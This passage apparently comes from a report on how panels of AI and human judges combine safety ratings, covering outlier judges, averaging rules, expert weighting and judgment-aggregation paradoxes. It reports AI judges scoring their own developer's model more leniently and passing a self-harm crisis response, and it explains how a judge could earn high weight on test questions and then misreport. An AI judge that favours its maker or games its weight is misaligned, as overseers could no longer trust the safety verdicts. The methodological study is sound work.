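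The contrast with *FUSE* also doesn't prove that biosecurity experts agree better than psychiatrists, because the ICC depends on how much the items differ. If the judge and remaining variances add up to 1, the ICC is 0.27 when the item variance is 0.37, and 0.9 when it is 9. The *FUSE* dialogues ranged from firm refusals to detailed protocols, which makes agreement easier.

### When the outlier is the lenient judge

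The judge that disagrees with the others can also be the most lenient one. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. The judges largely agreed on whether a user was in crisis, disagreeing on only 6.8 percent of messages. They disagreed more about how well the chatbot had responded. Claude rated 31 percent of the responses to a crisis as failures and GPT 27 percent, but Gemini only 10 percent. Gemini also scored messages from Google's own model almost a point higher, on a 0 to 5 scale, than the other two judges did.

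In the most worrying case, a user at risk of self-harm had the means at hand. The chatbot stayed warm but didn't direct the user to emergency help or involve a parent who was present. Gemini gave the chatbot 5 out of 5 for crisis handling. The three scores averaged above 3, clear of the failure line at 2.5.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that averaging is unsafe when one judge overlooks the most serious failures. A median would often solve this problem. If two judges give a response 2 and the third gives it 5, the mean is 3, a pass, while the median is 2, a failure. But neither rule helps with errors that all the judges share. The judges gave the same message an average empathy score above 4, although a psychologist gave it 0. The two other judges must therefore have averaged more than 3.5.

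Keeman and Keeman instead weight the judges separately for each quality. For crisis handling, Gemini gets 10 percent of the weight and the other two judges get 45 percent each. This reduced the average distance from the psychologist's scores from 0.74 to 0.52 points. They then trained a small model to reproduce the weighted scores, and they recommend it as a judge.

The evidence for this remedy is thin. The human reference ratings come from one psychologist, who works for the authors' company and helped design the test. Only about 11 of his ratings concern crisis handling. Keeman and Keeman say they have not yet validated the judge against agreement among several human raters, but that such a study is under way. They also overrode the psychologist on medical advice, because he tended to regard it as safe until it named a specific dose. His threshold was a choice about acceptable risk, and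 another clinician might have chosen differently.

The study also shows that a more sensitive judge can add false alarms to a panel. The psychologist saw a crisis in 12 of 173 messages. GPT flagged nine of those and five others, while Claude flagged ten of them and 15 others. By one psychologist's judgment, Claude caught one more crisis and raised ten more false alarms. That trade-off may be worthwhile when a flag only leads a person to take a second look.

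### Does agreement mean that the panel is right?

Full agreement is a fairly good sign that the judges are right. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges' votes with human labels of "safe" or "unsafe" for 84 actions by AI agents. When all five judges agreed, they matched the human label in 37 of 38 cases. When they split, the majority matched it in only 29 of 46, or 63 percent. Since there were only two possible labels, the outvoted judges matched it in the other 17.

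With so few cases, the true figure for split votes could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 75 percent. Shang and colleagues also chose the sample to include many split votes, so a panel shouldn't expect to be divided this often. The dissenters in the 17 cases may have been rating an action safe, so the result doesn't show how often lone high ratings are right. Still, a panel that treats a split vote as settled will be wrong much more often than one that treats it as a reason to review the case again.

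In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) formed every possible panel of three from six small models and had the panels judge five chatbots' responses to 5,000 prompts. The share of responses that were harmful rose with each additional flag, from none to three, and Chen and colleagues consider the step from one flag to two the most important. They say a single flag typically means that the response is ambiguous or that one judge made an error.

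A panel still can't ignore single flags. The typical panel's majority vote caught between 22 and 68 percent of harmful responses, depending on the chatbot, and the rest had one flag or none. The risk of harm also rises with the number of flags whenever independent judges flag harmful responses more often than safe ones, so this pattern is little evidence of how good these judges were. A larger AI model produced the reference labels, and another AI model, not a person, checked 100 of them.

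How informative a dissent is also depends on the question. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges answer six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe, was a refusal or gave warnings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

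| Question, for responses in English | Advice and automated decisions | Violence and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Does the model refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |

One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the financial advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. Its verdict stayed the same 85 percent of the time when the response was reworded and 80 percent when it was translated, so random error can explain only part of the disagreement. Haiku's stated reason suggests that it applies a different standard of acceptable risk. If Haiku alone flags a piece of financial advice, the flag probably reflects that standard rather than a problem with the advice. A lone flag on a violent request deserves more attention because these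 judges usually agree on such requests.

Consistency can also be misleading, because a panel that uses only part of the scale will agree closely but do badly at telling safe systems from dangerous ones. GPT-4o mini's safety verdicts on advice matched perfectly across six languages, apparently because it gave every response the same verdict. In *aipsy-judge*, the judges' agreement on whether the chatbot's tone was consistent had an alpha of 0.81, the highest of any quality, but nearly all their scores were 4 or 5.

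### Keeping the dissent visible

The simplest way for a panel to report more than a single number is to publish each rating as well, as in "median 3; ratings 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9". Readers can then see that the panel was divided and can work out the result under another rule. Jafari and colleagues, for example, released the psychiatrists' individual ratings along with the responses.

Publishing judges' names with their ratings makes biased judges easier to detect, as in figure skating, but could also discourage a judge from giving an unusual rating. A panel could instead publish the ratings without names and give the names to an auditor, though in a group of five, colleagues may still guess who gave the 9. If judges change their minds after a discussion, they can add a revised rating without deleting the original.

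The ratings show that someone disagrees, but readers also need to know why. A written minority opinion can explain this if it states what the judge observed, how someone else can reproduce it, and what result would change the judge's mind. In an appendix to the official commission's report on the 1986 space shuttle Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. An average would have hidden the size of that gap and who was on each side.

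Judges who give low ratings should also explain them, because the explanations sometimes contain warnings that the ratings leave out. In the self-harm case, GPT acknowledged in its explanation that it was under-responding to the severity. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes described a safety violation in its answers about helpfulness or warnings and still labelled the response safe. A person reading the explanations, or software searching them for hazards, can find problems that no rule for combining ratings would detect.

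If the high rating rests on a claim that others can check, the panel should test it. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of 20. If four judges try once each, there is an 81 percent chance that all four will see it fail, even though the fifth judge's success was real. Repeating the test once would prove little, because it takes 59 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. The judge who gave the high rating should help design the test, since that judge knows where to look, but someone else should run it.

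A good test can largely settle the matter. When only the fifth judge had a chance to see the problem, the chance of danger starts at 24 percent. A positive result on the follow-up test described earlier, which is right 90 percent of the time, raises it to 74 percent, and a negative result lowers it to 3 percent. More testing won't help if the dispute is about acceptable risk, so the panel should pass that question to whoever sets the standard.

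### The "surprisingly popular" answer

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a way to find out whether a minority knows something the majority doesn't. Each person answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If you ask a crowd whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people may say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. The people who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than the crowd predicted, and the method picks it even though most people said yes.

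The "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that gets a larger share of the vote than the judges predicted on average. In theory, it finds the right answer in a large enough crowd if people reason sensibly from what they know and share the same background assumptions. A panel of five is too small for this to hold. One "dangerous" rating is 20 percent of the vote, so the method picks "dangerous" whenever the judges' average prediction for that share is below 20 percent.

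That will happen often if danger is rare. With the judges from the quota example, a judge who sees signs of danger should expect about 22 percent of the panel to flag the system, and one who sees none should expect about 11 percent. If one judge on a panel of five flags it, the average prediction is 13 percent, but the actual share is 20 percent. The method therefore declares the system dangerous on a single flag and raises as many false alarms as a one-vote veto. One flag is also enough on a panel of seven, but a panel of nine needs two.

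The method also can't distinguish a judge with inside knowledge from one who misread the scale, since a lone mistaken flag is as surprising as a lone correct one. And AI judges may be poor at predicting one another's verdicts, especially if they don't know which models are on the panel.

The predictions may still help explain why a judge disagrees. A judge who gives a 9 and expects the others to give about 3 knows that the rating is unusual and may have evidence that the others haven't seen. If the judge instead expects four more 9s, they think the danger is obvious, and the panel should first check whether everyone read the same transcript and used the scale in the same direction.

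## How should a panel combine probabilities, and should better judges count for more?

Suppose the five judges estimate probabilities instead of rating danger on a scale. They put the chance that a model would give a novice real help with a biological weapon at 1, 1, 2, 3 and 40 percent. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the panel's estimate is 5 percent or more, a threshold that makes sense if a miss is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

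The panel could average the estimates, take their median or take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 1 percent becomes 1/99 and 40 percent becomes 2/3. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five odds, which is 0.0336. Converting this back to a probability with *o*/(1 + *o*) gives about 3.3 percent.

| Rule | Panel's estimate | 5 percent or more? | What the fifth judge must say to reach 5 percent |
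|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.4% | Yes | 18% |
| Median | 2% | No | No estimate is high enough |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.3% | No | About 86% |

Only the average keeps the minority warning. With estimates this low, it almost gives each judge a veto, because any judge who is worried enough can raise the average above the threshold alone.

The geometric mean, in turn, is more sensitive than the average to a single very low estimate. If one of the judges who said 1 percent says 0.001 percent instead, the average falls only from 9.4 to 9.2 percent, but the geometric mean falls from 3.3 to 0.8 percent. An estimate of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other four judges estimate. A panel that uses it should therefore set a lowest allowed estimate, such as 0.1 percent.

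Forecasters disagree about which rule is better. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average, using the example of someone who hears 1 percent from one expert and 10 percent from another and doesn't know which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is half of 1 percent plus half of 10 percent, or 5.5 percent. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2 percent, which would fall below the panel's threshold.

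The geometric mean is easier to justify when every expert has already weighed the others' arguments and an estimate of 0.1 percent reflects real knowledge. The arithmetic mean nearly ignores the difference between 0.1 and 0.01 percent, even though moving from one to the other may have taken a lot of evidence. But a safety panel is usually closer to the situation in the forum post. Its judges disagree because one of them has found something or made a mistake, and expected harm rises in proportion to the probability, so the arithmetic mean is the more natural choice.

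### When should the panel go further than its judges?

Two judges who each have a different piece of evidence for danger should together be more confident than either is alone. An average or median can't reflect this, because it stays within the range of their estimates. Some forecasters therefore move the pooled estimate away from 50 percent, usually by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. This is called extremising.

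*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the example of a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100 percent to explain when extremising helps. An expert who sees one flip land heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If two experts watched the same flip, the pooled estimate should also be 2/3. If they watched different flips and both saw heads, it should be 3/4. The less the experts' evidence overlaps, the more a panel should extremise.

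Teams that share their evidence have little to gain from extremising. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) often needs little or no extremising, because each forecast already contains most of what the team knows. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that extremising can also make an estimate worse. AI judges who read the same transcript share nearly all their evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of them shouldn't extremise.

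Moving the estimate away from 50 percent creates a further problem for rare harms, because it pushes the estimate towards zero. With a power of 1.5, the panel's average of 9.4 percent drops to 3.2 percent, and the safeguards no longer apply. But if only 1 percent of models are dangerous, the five estimates together are evidence of more danger than usual, so it would make more sense to move the estimate away from 1 percent than from 50. With the same power, this raises the geometric mean from 3.3 to 5.8 percent, which triggers the safeguards.

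The assumed base rate matters even more if the judges' evidence is completely independent. The panel should then divide each judge's odds by the base-rate odds to measure the strength of that judge's evidence, and multiply all five ratios together. The result is an 80 percent chance of danger with a base rate of 1 percent, but only 0.6 percent with a base rate of 5 percent, because the four low estimates then count as evidence of safety. Few panels know the base rate well enough to choose between these answers, which is a good reason not to adjust the pooled estimate.

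### How Cooke's classical model weights experts

All three rules count every judge equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they answer test questions, a method known as the classical model. Engineers and scientists have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the steps.

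Each expert answers test questions from their field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers across all the questions.

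**Calibration.** If *s* is the share of true answers that fell into a bin and *p* the share that should have, the organisers compute

*T* = 2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where *N* is the number of questions. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose there are ten questions. An expert with one true answer below the 5–95 percent range, one above it and four in each middle bin scores 0.83. With two answers on each side the score falls to 0.10, and with three on each side to 0.0018.

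The model also scores experts on informativeness, because an expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges. This score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over the whole plausible range, and narrower ranges score higher. For a quantity between 0 and 100, an expert who answers 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16, and one who answers 25, 30 and 35 scores 1.77.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness. Calibration affects the weight more, because it can vary a thousandfold while informativeness seldom varies by more than a few times. The expert who scored 0.0018 for calibration would get 0.3 percent of the weight if they gave the narrower ranges and the expert who scored 0.83 gave the wider ones. Experts below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the same test questions.

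The panel's answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their stated ranges instead is a common mistake. If one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints produces 5 to 6, a narrow range that neither expert considers likely (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*).

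In the panel that said 1, 1, 2, 3 and 40 percent, weighting could decide the outcome. If the other four judges share the remaining weight equally, the judge who said 40 percent needs at least 8.5 percent of the weight for the average to reach 5 percent. If that judge falls below the cut-off and gets no weight, the average is 1.75 percent and the warning is lost.

### Does weighting beat treating experts equally?

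Experts differ widely, and luck alone doesn't explain the differences. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences in experts' scores were due to luck by randomly reshuffling answers among the members of each panel. The gap they found between the real and shuffled panels would arise by chance less than about one time in a million.

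It's harder to show that weights predict performance on new questions, because the quantities that panels care about seldom become known. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke therefore split the test questions in each of 33 studies, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. They set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and scored the panel on the rest, for every possible split. The weighted panel had a better combined score than the equally weighted one in 26 studies. In a collection extended to 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that the weighted panel did better in 42.

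The combined score is calibration times informativeness, and weighting improved only informativeness. In the larger collection, the weighted panels' average calibration score on new questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. The weighted panels still had higher combined scores because they gave narrower ranges. An engineer choosing the height of a dam may welcome narrower ranges, but a safety panel has less reason to, since the high end of a wide range may contain the warning.

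Weighting can also reduce a panel to one person. In 14 of the 33 studies, the weighted panel scored exactly the same as its best expert, which suggests this expert had all the weight. In the larger collection, the advantage over equal weights was greatest in such cases. So the model seems to work mainly by finding one excellent expert. This is useful for estimating a quantity, but it leaves no second judge to notice what the first one missed.

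Weighting won in 44 of 45 studies in an early comparison, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that the researchers used the model's own score and the same questions that had set the weights. Robert Clemen instead left out one question at a time and predicted it from the others. Weighting then won in nine of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later did the same with 40 studies and found no significant difference.

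Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads, another gives it 20 percent, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, so the panel gives tails a 50 percent chance. If one of the tails is left out, the first expert looks four times as likely to be right and gets four times the weight. The panel then gives tails only a 32 percent chance when it predicts the omitted toss.

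This is a good answer to Clemen's method, and the later studies test the weights on new questions. But their measure of success is still the classical model's own score, and Cooke is an author of both. For point estimates, Cooke and colleagues used a more neutral measure, the distance to the truth. Averaging experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted panel, and 1.46 times that of a panel that averaged whole distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, which a panel can do without any test questions. The comparison also seems to include the questions that set the weights, so it probably overstates the benefit of weighting.

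Calleo identified another weakness in the calibration score, which assumes that the test questions are independent. Their answers often share a cause, such as an economic shock that affects several countries, so a well-calibrated expert can miss many of them for a single reason. In simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68 percent of calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5 percent. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions were only as informative as 11 to 13 independent ones.

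Test questions about AI are likely to have this problem. If the questions all ask how well new models will do on benchmarks, one unexpectedly good year could make a careful expert look badly calibrated on all of them.

### Weights for AI judges

AI judges can answer hundreds of test questions, which makes weighting them much easier. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapts Cooke's idea to panels of three and seven language models that gave a probability for each option in multiple-choice questions. It replaces Cooke's two scores with one. A model's weight in each subject is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers on the test questions. A model that typically gives the correct answer a probability of 80 percent gets twice the weight of one that typically gives it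 40 percent.

| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge | Three strong models | Seven mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Equal averaging | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| Majority vote | 87.0% | 84.2% |
| Performance weights | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Best single model | 87.8% | 88.0% |

Weighting helped more when the panel contained weaker models, but it did little better than picking the best model. It did reduce confident mistakes. In the mixed panel, 1.8 percent of weighted answers were wrong with a confidence above 70 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for the best single model and 5.0 percent for majority vote. Weighting reached 85.9 percent accuracy with only five test questions per subject, and 87.4 percent with 50.

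*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues against dropping a panel's weak judges altogether. In theory, a judge who is right 30 percent of the time is as useful on a yes-or-no question as one who is right 70 percent of the time, because the panel can reverse the first judge's votes. Only a judge who is right exactly half the time adds nothing. If the panel knows how to interpret every vote, an extra judge can't make its probabilities worse on average.

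Li tested this on four collections of paired answers, with panels of 38 to 174 AI judges. The method estimates each judge's accuracy from labelled items, weights the votes accordingly and then adjusts the resulting probability with a fitted curve. Before the adjustment, dropping weak judges helped. On JudgeBench, one of the collections, the three most accurate judges were right 80.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.9 percent for the full panel. After the adjustment, the full panel gave better probabilities than the top three or top five judges in all four collections. Li recommends keeping all usable judges when at least 30 labelled items are available.

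The adjusted results look too good, though. Li measures error by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, and reports an average of 0.016 for the full panel on JudgeBench. The error is at least 0.69 on any item where the panel gives the correct answer a probability below one half, so this can have happened on at most 2.3 percent of items. Before the adjustment, the panel was wrong on 26 percent. A simple curve can't normally correct that many mistakes. It could if nearly all items had the same correct label, because the fitted curve would then favour that label whatever the judges' ratings were. Someone should rule this out before a safety panel relies on the result.

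In the test closest to a small panel, Li reduced the JudgeBench panel to nine judges from different families and tried all 511 possible subsets. The selected subsets, which averaged 4.5 judges, did as well as all nine.

### Estimating before and after a discussion

A panel can also improve its estimates without weighting its members, by using a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this with 272 experts. For questions such as how vulnerable a sector is, it declared a consensus if at least 90 percent of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60 percent were on the median. If all 272 experts answered, 27 could give an extreme warning without preventing a consensus, but in a panel of five, a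 single such warning could prevent one.

For severity, the study asked each expert to spread their probability over five levels of harm and reported the averages. An expert who thinks harm will probably be minor but has a 10 percent chance of being catastrophic can say so, and that 10 percent is included in the group's average.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert first makes an independent estimate and writes down the reasons. The organisers then lead a discussion of the points on which the experts disagree most, the experts estimate again, and the organisers pool the second estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree or change their estimates.

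Making the first estimate independently protects it from the kind of social pressure that misled Hu and Qu's AI judges. But a panel that never talks can't learn why the fifth judge said 40 percent. The change between the first and second estimates can help show whether judges learned something or gave in to pressure. If the other four move from between 1 and 3 percent to 20 percent after seeing the fifth judge's transcript, they have learned something from it. If the fifth judge drops from 40 to 3 percent and can't name a new fact, social pressure is a more likely explanation.

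### How small panels have estimated risks from AI

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol with nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they had invited. The experts estimated how much AI systems of different abilities would help criminals attack small companies with ransomware. For each quantity, such as the number of attackers, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds or the damage, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

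The team turned every answer into a probability distribution. A computer then repeatedly picked one of the nine experts at random and drew values from that expert's distributions, which is the same as averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights. The resulting mean risk was above the middle half of the results, so a small share of very high values determined it, much as the 40 percent determines the average in the example. The median would have been far lower.

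Equal weighting also let some questionable answers count as much as the others. One expert estimated that a risk factor would be a third as high with AI as without it, and another gave the same estimate however capable the AI was. Weighting the experts by their answers to test questions might have reduced the influence of these two, but asking each of them a follow-up question would have been simpler.

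Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. A low correlation may be a sign of overconfidence, but an expert with private evidence would also give narrow ranges far from the average, so the check shouldn't determine anyone's weight.

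An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), applied a similar method to a narrower question. Cybersecurity experts saw the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve on a hacking benchmark and estimated the chance that a criminal group with access to that model would successfully develop and deploy malware. The organisers pooled the estimates mathematically and didn't require the experts to agree.

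Because such studies take experts weeks or months, researchers have tried to replace the experts with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives a panel of language models different expert personas and has them revise their estimates after anonymous feedback. It leaves the pooling rule open, on the grounds that the right one depends on how people will use the result.

Murray and colleagues compared their human experts with five personas of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the humans' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and its estimate of total risk could be more than ten times lower. The personas' estimates also varied less than the humans' did. A panel that treated this agreement as certainty would be confident in a figure that may be much too low. A second round of estimates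 didn't noticeably improve the personas' answers, perhaps because five copies of one model have little new information to exchange.

### Too few test questions for rare harms

Human panels that rate catastrophic risks can't easily use Cooke's weights, because such events have rarely or never happened. A panel would need about 260 predictions with known outcomes to have an 80 percent chance of noticing that events a judge calls 1 percent likely actually happen 3 percent of the time. The 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed had only 7 to 17 test questions each.

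Panels can ask about related quantities instead, such as how many participants in a trial will complete a laboratory task with a model's help, or how many attempts an AI agent will need to break into a test network. These are more informative than rare yes-or-no events, because every result shows whether the judge's range was too narrow. But a judge who predicts trial results well may not be good at estimating the chance of an attack, which also depends on criminals' intentions and on defences. The cross-validation record doesn't show whether this skill carries over, because it compares test questions with others from the same study.

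Each additional similar question adds less information. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them provides no more information than about 15 independent questions. A panel should therefore draw its questions from different domains and years, and treat the weights as rough estimates.

### Can a judge exploit the weights?

A judge can manipulate an average of probabilities just as they can an average of ratings, and a larger weight makes this easier. With equal weights, the judge whose true estimate is 40 percent can raise the panel's estimate from 9.4 to 21.4 percent by reporting 100 percent. If that judge has 40 percent of the weight and the others have 15 percent each, the same exaggeration raises the panel's estimate from 17 to 41 percent.

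A weighted median avoids this. To find it, the panel lists the estimates in ascending order and takes the first at which the cumulative weight reaches half. With the same unequal weights, the result is 3 percent, however far above that the fifth judge's estimate is. As long as the panel fixes the weights beforehand, the weighted median is non-manipulable, like the ordinary median. But a judge with more than half the weight decides the result alone, and Cooke's method often gives one expert that much.

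Unlike equal weights, performance weights can also be exploited by a judge who wants to influence one important decision. The judge can answer the test questions carefully, earn a large weight and then misreport on the case that matters. Zheng and Zhang showed that performance weights can neutralise bad judges even when those judges are the majority. In one experiment, three real models shared a panel with five artificial judges that were reliable in general but confidently wrong about economics. Equal averaging got 67 percent of the economics questions right, and performance weights got 89 percent. But the method caught the artificial judges because they also failed the economics test questions, which a strategic judge would have answered correctly.

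Panels can make this harder by hiding test questions among real cases, which is practical with AI judges as long as they can't tell the two apart. Panels can also set a maximum weight for each judge, to limit how much a trusted judge can distort the result by lying, and a minimum weight, to protect the minority warning. In the example, the minimum would have to be at least 8.5 percent.

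## What goes wrong when a panel rates several linked questions?

Safety decisions often depend on several questions, and a rule that works well on each question alone can produce contradictory answers across them. Suppose three judges agree that a developer should hold back any model that has a dangerous capability and inadequate safeguards, and release any other model.

| | Dangerous capability? | Safeguards inadequate? | Hold the model back? |
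|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the panel's aren't, because a majority affirms each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The developer could quote the last column, and its critics could quote the first two.

Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Kornhauser and Sager described it in 1986 for courts. Most judges may find that a contract existed, and most may find that the defendant broke it, yet most may also find the defendant not liable. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to 1922 and 1952.

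The contradiction can be common. If five judges are each right 70 percent of the time on each premise, independently, the panel contradicts itself on 22 percent of the models that the developer should hold back. At this accuracy, adding judges makes the contradiction more frequent, because each judge has only a 49 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7) of getting both premises right. A very large panel would almost certainly affirm both premises and reject the conclusion. If each judge's accuracy is above about 71 percent, the contradiction becomes rarer as the panel grows. List's *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005) gives the general conditions under which the chance of a contradiction approaches 100 percent or zero.

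### The same problem with numbers

Taking the median or average rating for each question can also produce inconsistent results. Dietrich and List give the example of three experts who forecast a country's productivity (output per worker), employment and total output, which is the product of the other two.

| | Productivity (euros) | Workers | Output (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 |
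| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 |

Multiplying the median productivity by the median employment gives 2,756 billion, but the median output is 2,900 billion. Multiplying the averages gives 3,090 billion, but the average output is 3,016 billion.

These gaps are small, but gaps in risk estimates can be large. Suppose three judges estimate the chance of an attack and the damage it would do. The first says 10 percent and $1 billion, the second 10 percent and $100 million, and the third 1 percent and $1 billion. If the panel multiplies each judge's two estimates and then takes the median, the expected losses are $100 million, $10 million and $10 million, and the median is $10 million. If it takes the median chance and the median damage first and then multiplies,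 it gets 10 percent of $1 billion, or $100 million, which is ten times as much.

### Six conditions that no rule can meet

A cleverer rule can't remove the problem without a sacrifice elsewhere. List and Pettit proved the first theorem to this effect for yes-or-no questions in 2002, and Dietrich and List extended the idea in 2026 to questions with any number of possible answers. They consider questions linked in such a way that at least one contradiction takes three or more answers to produce. In the opening example, "yes, yes, no" is a contradiction, but any two of those answers could be true together. For such questions, no rule meets all six of these conditions:

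| Condition | What it requires | A remedy that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works for any ratings, as long as each judge's own are consistent | Use medians only when the judges fall in the same order on every question |
| Collective rationality | The panel answers every question, and its answers are consistent | Require a supermajority for each answer, or vote only on the conclusion |
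| Anonymity | It makes no difference which judge gave which ratings | Let one designated judge's answers stand |
| Pairwise neutrality | If the judges split into two camps, the winner depends on who is in each camp, whichever answers each supports | Require unanimity for an alarm, or let one flag raise it |
| Issuewise independence | The result on a question depends only on the ratings for that question | Decide the premises and derive the conclusion |
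| Reinforcement monotonicity | The result stays the same when a judge switches to it | Average the ratings, if the link between the questions is a sum |

Their second impossibility theorem shows that a rule that judges can't manipulate can't meet the first four conditions, because it has to meet the last two. A panel that wants consistent answers, equal judges and no restrictions on their ratings must therefore either favour some answers over others or accept that judges will sometimes gain by misreporting.

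One remedy, giving up universality, works when judges differ only in strictness. The strictest judge then gives the highest rating on every question, and the same judge is always in the middle, so the medians are that judge's answers. But judges who have noticed different problems don't keep the same order from question to question, and the panel can't forbid them to disagree.

Requiring a supermajority for each answer can leave questions unanswered. According to *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007), when the largest basic contradiction involves three answers, requiring more than two thirds of the votes for every answer guarantees consistency. An answer then needs all three votes on a panel of three, four of five, five of seven or seven of nine. In the opening example every vote is 2–1, so the panel would have no answer to any of the three questions, and someone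 would still have to decide what happens to the model.

The same paper gives inequalities for finding quotas that are consistent and leave no gaps. If the questions are linked by "and", as in the opening example, and nobody disputes the link, the only solution is unanimity. The panel affirms each premise, and holds the model back, only if every judge agrees, so any judge can block an alarm. If the link is "or", for example if the developer should hold the model back when it is dangerous in cybersecurity or in biology, the only solution is a quota of one. One judge's flag is then enough to establish a hazard and hold the model back. This one-vote veto may raise too many false alarms, but it is always consistent on questions linked by "or".

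A panel can also vote on the questions in sequence and let earlier answers bind later ones. This guarantees consistency but gives power to whoever sets the order. If the three judges vote first on whether to hold the model back, they decide against it. If they then affirm the dangerous capability, they have to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, although two of the three consider them inadequate. A developer who set the order could use this to get its safeguards certified.

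The panel could choose the consistent set of answers that differs least from the judges' answers overall. This avoids the problem, but it doesn't settle the example either, because the three judges' own sets of answers tie.

### Deciding by premises or by the conclusion

Most of the debate concerns two procedures. Under the premise-based procedure, the panel votes separately on the capability and the safeguards, then derives its decision from those two results. In the opening example, this leads it to hold the model back. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the panel votes only on whether to hold the model back, and in the same example it releases the model.

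Both procedures avoid contradictions, but the conclusion-based one does so by leaving the premises undecided. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) says that deciding only the conclusion may be enough in law but not for aggregation problems in general. It is also a drawback in safety work, because if the panel holds back a model, the developer needs to know whether to fix the safeguards or remove the capability.

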